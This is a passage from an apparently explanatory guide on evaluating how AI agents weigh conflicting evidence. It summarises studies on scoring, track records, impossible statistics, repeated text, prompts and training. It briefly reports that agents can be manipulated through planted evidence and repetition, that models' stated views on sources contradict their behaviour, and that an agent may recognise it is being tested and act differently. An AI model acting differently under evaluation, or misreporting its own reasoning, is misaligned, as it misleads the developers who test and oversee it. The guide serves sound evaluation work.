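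### Scoring stated probabilities

J needs a yes-or-no verdict, but an agent should usually state a probability. The Brier score measures how good those probabilities are:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

An agent's probability judgements can be tested with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability the agent gives each claim and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Suppose an agent judges 100 claims, of which 80 are true, but can't tell which. It does best by giving each claim a probability of 80%, which scores 0.16. Its score would be worse if it were overconfident and gave each one 100% (0.20), or if it hedged and gave each one 50% (0.25).

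An agent's score also depends on the mix of true and false claims in the test. If 90% of the claims are false, an agent can answer "10%" every time and get a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better, without reading anything. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the best constant answer is 50%, which scores 0.25. A developer should either balance the test or report how much the agent improves on the best constant answer.

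In an invented case, the developer can also calculate how far the agent's belief should move. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) did this with a Gemma model and a Qwen model. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading another predictor's answer and how often that predictor was right. With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. If a predictor is never right, its answer must be wrong. Both models moved substantially toward the predictor's answer when its stated reliability was 25% and when it was 0%. They also moved further at 1% than at 5%.

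A developer can also test whether an agent mistakes copies for new evidence by showing it one report, then five copies of it, then 20. If the agent knows that they are copies, the probability it assigns to the report's claim should not change. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* found in a simulation that treating reports with one origin as independent makes an estimate steadily more overconfident as reports accumulate.

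### Checking the reasons and the action

An agent can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, as Misbar did with the badge in the fake Maduro picture. To check for this, the developer can give a reviewer the agent's reasons and cited pages without the verdict, and ask which verdict this material supports. The developer can also change whichever fact the agent called decisive and rerun the case. If the verdict stays the same, that fact probably wasn't decisive.

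The reviewer needs the cited pages because an agent's reasons can sound convincing even when the evidence doesn't support them. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, all 14 models accepted rumours that no single piece of evidence established, and 12 of them did so more than 65% of the time. An agent could guess a connection and then give an explanation that makes it look well founded.

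An agent's reasons can also leave out opposing evidence. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) describes software that splits an answer into claims, compares each one with every source document, and counts the claims that some documents support and others contradict. A claim that acknowledges the disagreement is less likely to count against the answer, because documents on both sides can support part of it.

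On 100 questions with conflicting sources, the software counted 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's answers as contested in this way. Prompts asking for balance lowered the share only to 50%. With Qwen3-32B, one such prompt lowered it from 54% to 52%, but another raised it to 56%.

The test should also record the agent's final action in each case. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* argues that a reliable system has to consider how a check can change the final outcome. An agent might give a forged invoice a 30% chance of being genuine and pay it anyway. A Brier score wouldn't reveal this. In Aggarwal's experiment, models could become much more willing to answer while their probabilities barely changed.

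### Recognising a better source without relying on it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, used matched cases to find out which features of evidence influence a model's choice. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios and asked 13 models 48 separate questions about each. In one scenario, two sources disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. One source was right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight.

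The researchers swapped only the two track records and measured how much the models' choices changed. In a separate conversation, they asked the models which source had the better record. They also varied whether the reports were based on separate pieces of evidence or a shared one, when the reported event happened, and which report appeared first in the text.

The table shows results for seven of the models in the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last four columns give the size of the change in percentage points.

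| Model | Recognised the better source | Track records swapped | Separate or shared evidence | Time of event | Order in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | 13.8 |
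| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | 43.7 |

All seven models nearly always identified the source with the better record. GPT-6 Sol switched to the other source every time the records were swapped, while Qwen3.8-27B never did. A developer who only asked these models which source was more reliable would have judged them equally good.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately set no right answer for how far the choices should have moved. With the correction for short track records given earlier, the sources' estimated accuracies are 80% and 50%. If nothing else favoured either cabinet, the better source's claim would be four times as likely to be true as the other's, and a model forced to choose should always follow it, as GPT-6 Sol did.

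But the scenarios also included a trusted record of where the binder was earlier that day, and both newer reports were missing part of the binder's identifying number. A model could reasonably give the trusted record a lot of weight, so a score below 100 doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake. Still, a model that never changes its choice is probably giving track records too little weight.

The results on independence also need careful reading, because a model's sensitivity to shared origins can vary with how the sources are arranged. In one comparison, GPT-5.4 moved by 70 points depending on whether the reports came from separate evidence, and GPT-6 Sol moved by less than one. But GPT-6 Sol moved by 42 points in another comparison, where two messengers passed on either the same record or two separate ones. A developer should therefore test the arrangement of sources that the agent will meet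 in use. Repeating one message, which adds no evidence, moved Claude Opus 4.7 by 17 points and GPT-6 Sol by 23 in the opposite direction.

Every model in the table was right at least 96% of the time when a trusted record settled where the binder was. A test with only questions that have clear answers would have shown almost none of these differences.

### Statistics that can't be right

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) ran over a million trials to see whether models check the numbers they rely on. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources gave estimates of the same figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. The researchers changed only how one source, an analyst, presented an estimate.

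In one version, the analyst reported that 75% of customers stayed, based on 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. A confidence interval shows how precisely a sample can pin down a figure. This one is impossibly narrow, because a sample of that size would normally give:

75% ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 75% ± 1.7 percentage points

The analyst would have needed about eight million accounts to justify the interval.

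Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence like this:

influence = (model's estimate − others' average) / (analyst's estimate − others' average)

An influence score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. In one trial, the other sources put retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's tiny interval suspicious but still gave the analysis significant weight and settled on 52–55%, an influence score of 0.82 to 0.91.

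When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, describing a plausible method greatly increased the analyst's influence on the models, and adding valid statistics increased it further. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones, when they should have added none or reduced the analyst's influence. But descriptions of unsuitable methods in heavy jargon gave the analyst hardly any influence, so sounding technical wasn't always enough to sway the models.

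The models could often find the flaw when they saw the message alone and were told to review its statistics. Each identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of reviews. In an example about disease, five of the six caught an impossibly high correlation at least 75% of the time. But in an example about advertising, no model found the flaw in more than 23% of reviews. The models mostly lacked the skill to find that flaw, so missing it in the chat doesn't show that they failed to use a skill they had.

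All six models also criticised every valid message in these reviews. Pradhan and Goley counted a detection only when a review named the specific flaw. If they had counted any criticism, every model would have appeared to catch every fake.

In the chat, Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible retention figures in 15% of its written reasoning, and Sonnet 4.5 in 29%. When they did, they still endorsed the analyst 65% and 48% of the time, respectively. A developer who reviews an agent's reasoning should therefore check both whether the agent mentioned a doubt and whether the doubt changed its conclusion.

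### Preferred sources and repeated text

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested which kinds of sources AI models prefer when nothing else favours one claim over the other. They gave 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and organisations. The tables in each pair disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to each answer, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured the change.

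Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. This ranking is a defensible starting point, though a government agency may be a poor source on its own misconduct. The sources were invented and had no track records, so the study can't show whether following the ranking makes a model more accurate.

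When the researchers showed a government table once and a conflicting social media table twice, every model reversed its ranking and favoured the social media version, even if both copies came from the same account. Repeating the table shifted preferences by about 30 percentage points on average. The shift was about 34 points when the two copies came from different accounts. When a single table carried both accounts' names, the shift was only about 6 points, and the models still preferred the government version.

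The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, and hardly at all to a second source. An agent that puts 30 search results into its context at once is vulnerable to this, so a developer should test it with both repeated text and independent sources.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's answer significantly contradicted its behaviour when the tables conflicted. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that a model's statements about sources poorly predict how it uses them.

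### Warnings and blanket doubt

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Pradhan and Goley tried three prompts. The first, a general instruction to think critically, had no meaningful effect. The second told models to check that the statistics were consistent, and the third gave them a checklist of the exact flaws to look for. The table shows the analyst's influence on three of the six models.

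| Model and prompt | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no warning | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, verify statistics | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, checklist | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no warning | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verify statistics | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, checklist | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
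| GPT-5.4, no warning | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4, verify statistics | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4, checklist | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the warnings produced general doubt, because trust in valid statistics fell too. The instruction to verify statistics lowered Sonnet 4.5's trust in valid and invalid statistics by similar amounts and left the model no better at telling them apart.

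The other results don't support such a strong conclusion. The same instruction greatly lowered Opus 4.5's trust in impossible figures while barely lowering its trust in valid ones, and the checklist widened the difference between the two in all six models. In two of the models not shown, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1, the checklist also increased trust in impossible figures, which is a bad result even though trust in valid ones rose more. The checklist is also unrealistic, because a developer would have to know the flaw in advance.

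### Telling a model how to weigh evidence

Zhang and colleagues had more success with instructions about how to weigh evidence. In another experiment, on three Qwen models, they restated the relevant facts, such as each source's track record and where its evidence came from, just before the final question. They then arranged the same facts in a ledger. Finally, they added a general principle, which was to consider track records, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when events happened, without counting repeated reports as independent or relying on the order of the text.

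The table shows how many percentage points the models' choices moved when the researchers swapped the track records.

| Model | Original | Facts restated | Ledger | Ledger and principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.6 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |

Adding the principle to the ledger increased the effect of track records by 39 and 47 points in the two larger models. Irrelevant text of similar length had no such effect, so the increase wasn't due to length alone. Track records still had no effect on the smallest model, although the principle made it respond more to whether evidence was independent. All three models remained 100% accurate when a trusted record settled the question.

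This is good evidence that a stated principle can change what a model relies on. It doesn't show that the new choices were more accurate, since the unresolved scenarios had no official answer. The researchers also supplied every source's record, which a real agent would have to find. Even so, it takes little effort to have an agent list each source's record, evidence, origin and date just before it decides.

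### Training on sound and misleading evidence together

The evidence for training is stronger, but the mix of examples matters a great deal. Sun and colleagues compared several remedies on Llama-3.2-3B, a small older model. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly.

| Version | No added material | Misleading material | Correct material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% |
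| With a warning prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% |
| Trained on misleading material only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% |
| Trained on a balanced mix | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% |

Training only on misleading material made the model better at resisting it, but accuracy with correct material fell by 22 points. A test that used only misleading material would still have ranked this version narrowly first of the four. The balanced mix, with equal shares of misleading, correct, irrelevant and no material, gave almost the same resistance without making the model ignore correct material. When the same method was used on another model, Qwen3-4B, misleading material overturned 16.3% of its correct answers, down from 35.0%.

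The warning prompt also did surprisingly well, with hardly any loss on correct material. One likely reason is that a warned model could often work out the answer itself instead of relying on the material. An agent judging a clip from this morning usually can't do that, so it is also uncertain how well the balanced training would carry over to news.

Schuster and colleagues trained another small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79% when a government source competed with an unattributed table. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. Its training included no government or social media sources. A prompt alone reduced the effect in the models they tested, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences.

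### What these tests leave out

All three main studies use invented scenarios, which stop a model from answering from memory and let researchers know or control the facts, as in the Synthetic Web experiment. But a real agent is rarely told that a source was right seven times out of eight. The tests therefore leave out some skills an agent needs, such as noticing that a track record is missing.

Many of the models tested are also old. Pradhan and Goley used GPT-5.4 and the Claude 4.5 models, and Schuster and colleagues used 13 models that are older still. Results can change greatly between versions. In Zhang and colleagues' test, swapping the track records moved GPT-5.4's choices by 6 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 100. Developers should rerun these tests whenever the model behind an agent changes.

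None of the three studies used actual recordings. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios describe photographs and audio in words, so they can't show whether a realistic voice would persuade a model more than a written description of one. At least part of a developer's test should use actual files, including muffled phone calls and compressed video.

An agent may also realise that it is being tested, which could give it good reason to be more suspicious than usual. If half the items in tests are fake but only 2% are fake in its ordinary work, it should start with a higher prior probability that a test item is fake. Its results will then overstate the share of fakes it would catch at work and the share of genuine items it would reject.

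A developer can reduce this problem by adding a few known fakes to a copy of the agent's ordinary workload, with payments and outgoing messages switched off. At a realistic rate of 2%, a test with 100 fakes would need 4,900 genuine items, which is practical only if the developer already has plenty of material of known origin. Some of the genuine items should be about surprising recent events, since a suspicious agent is most likely to reject those.
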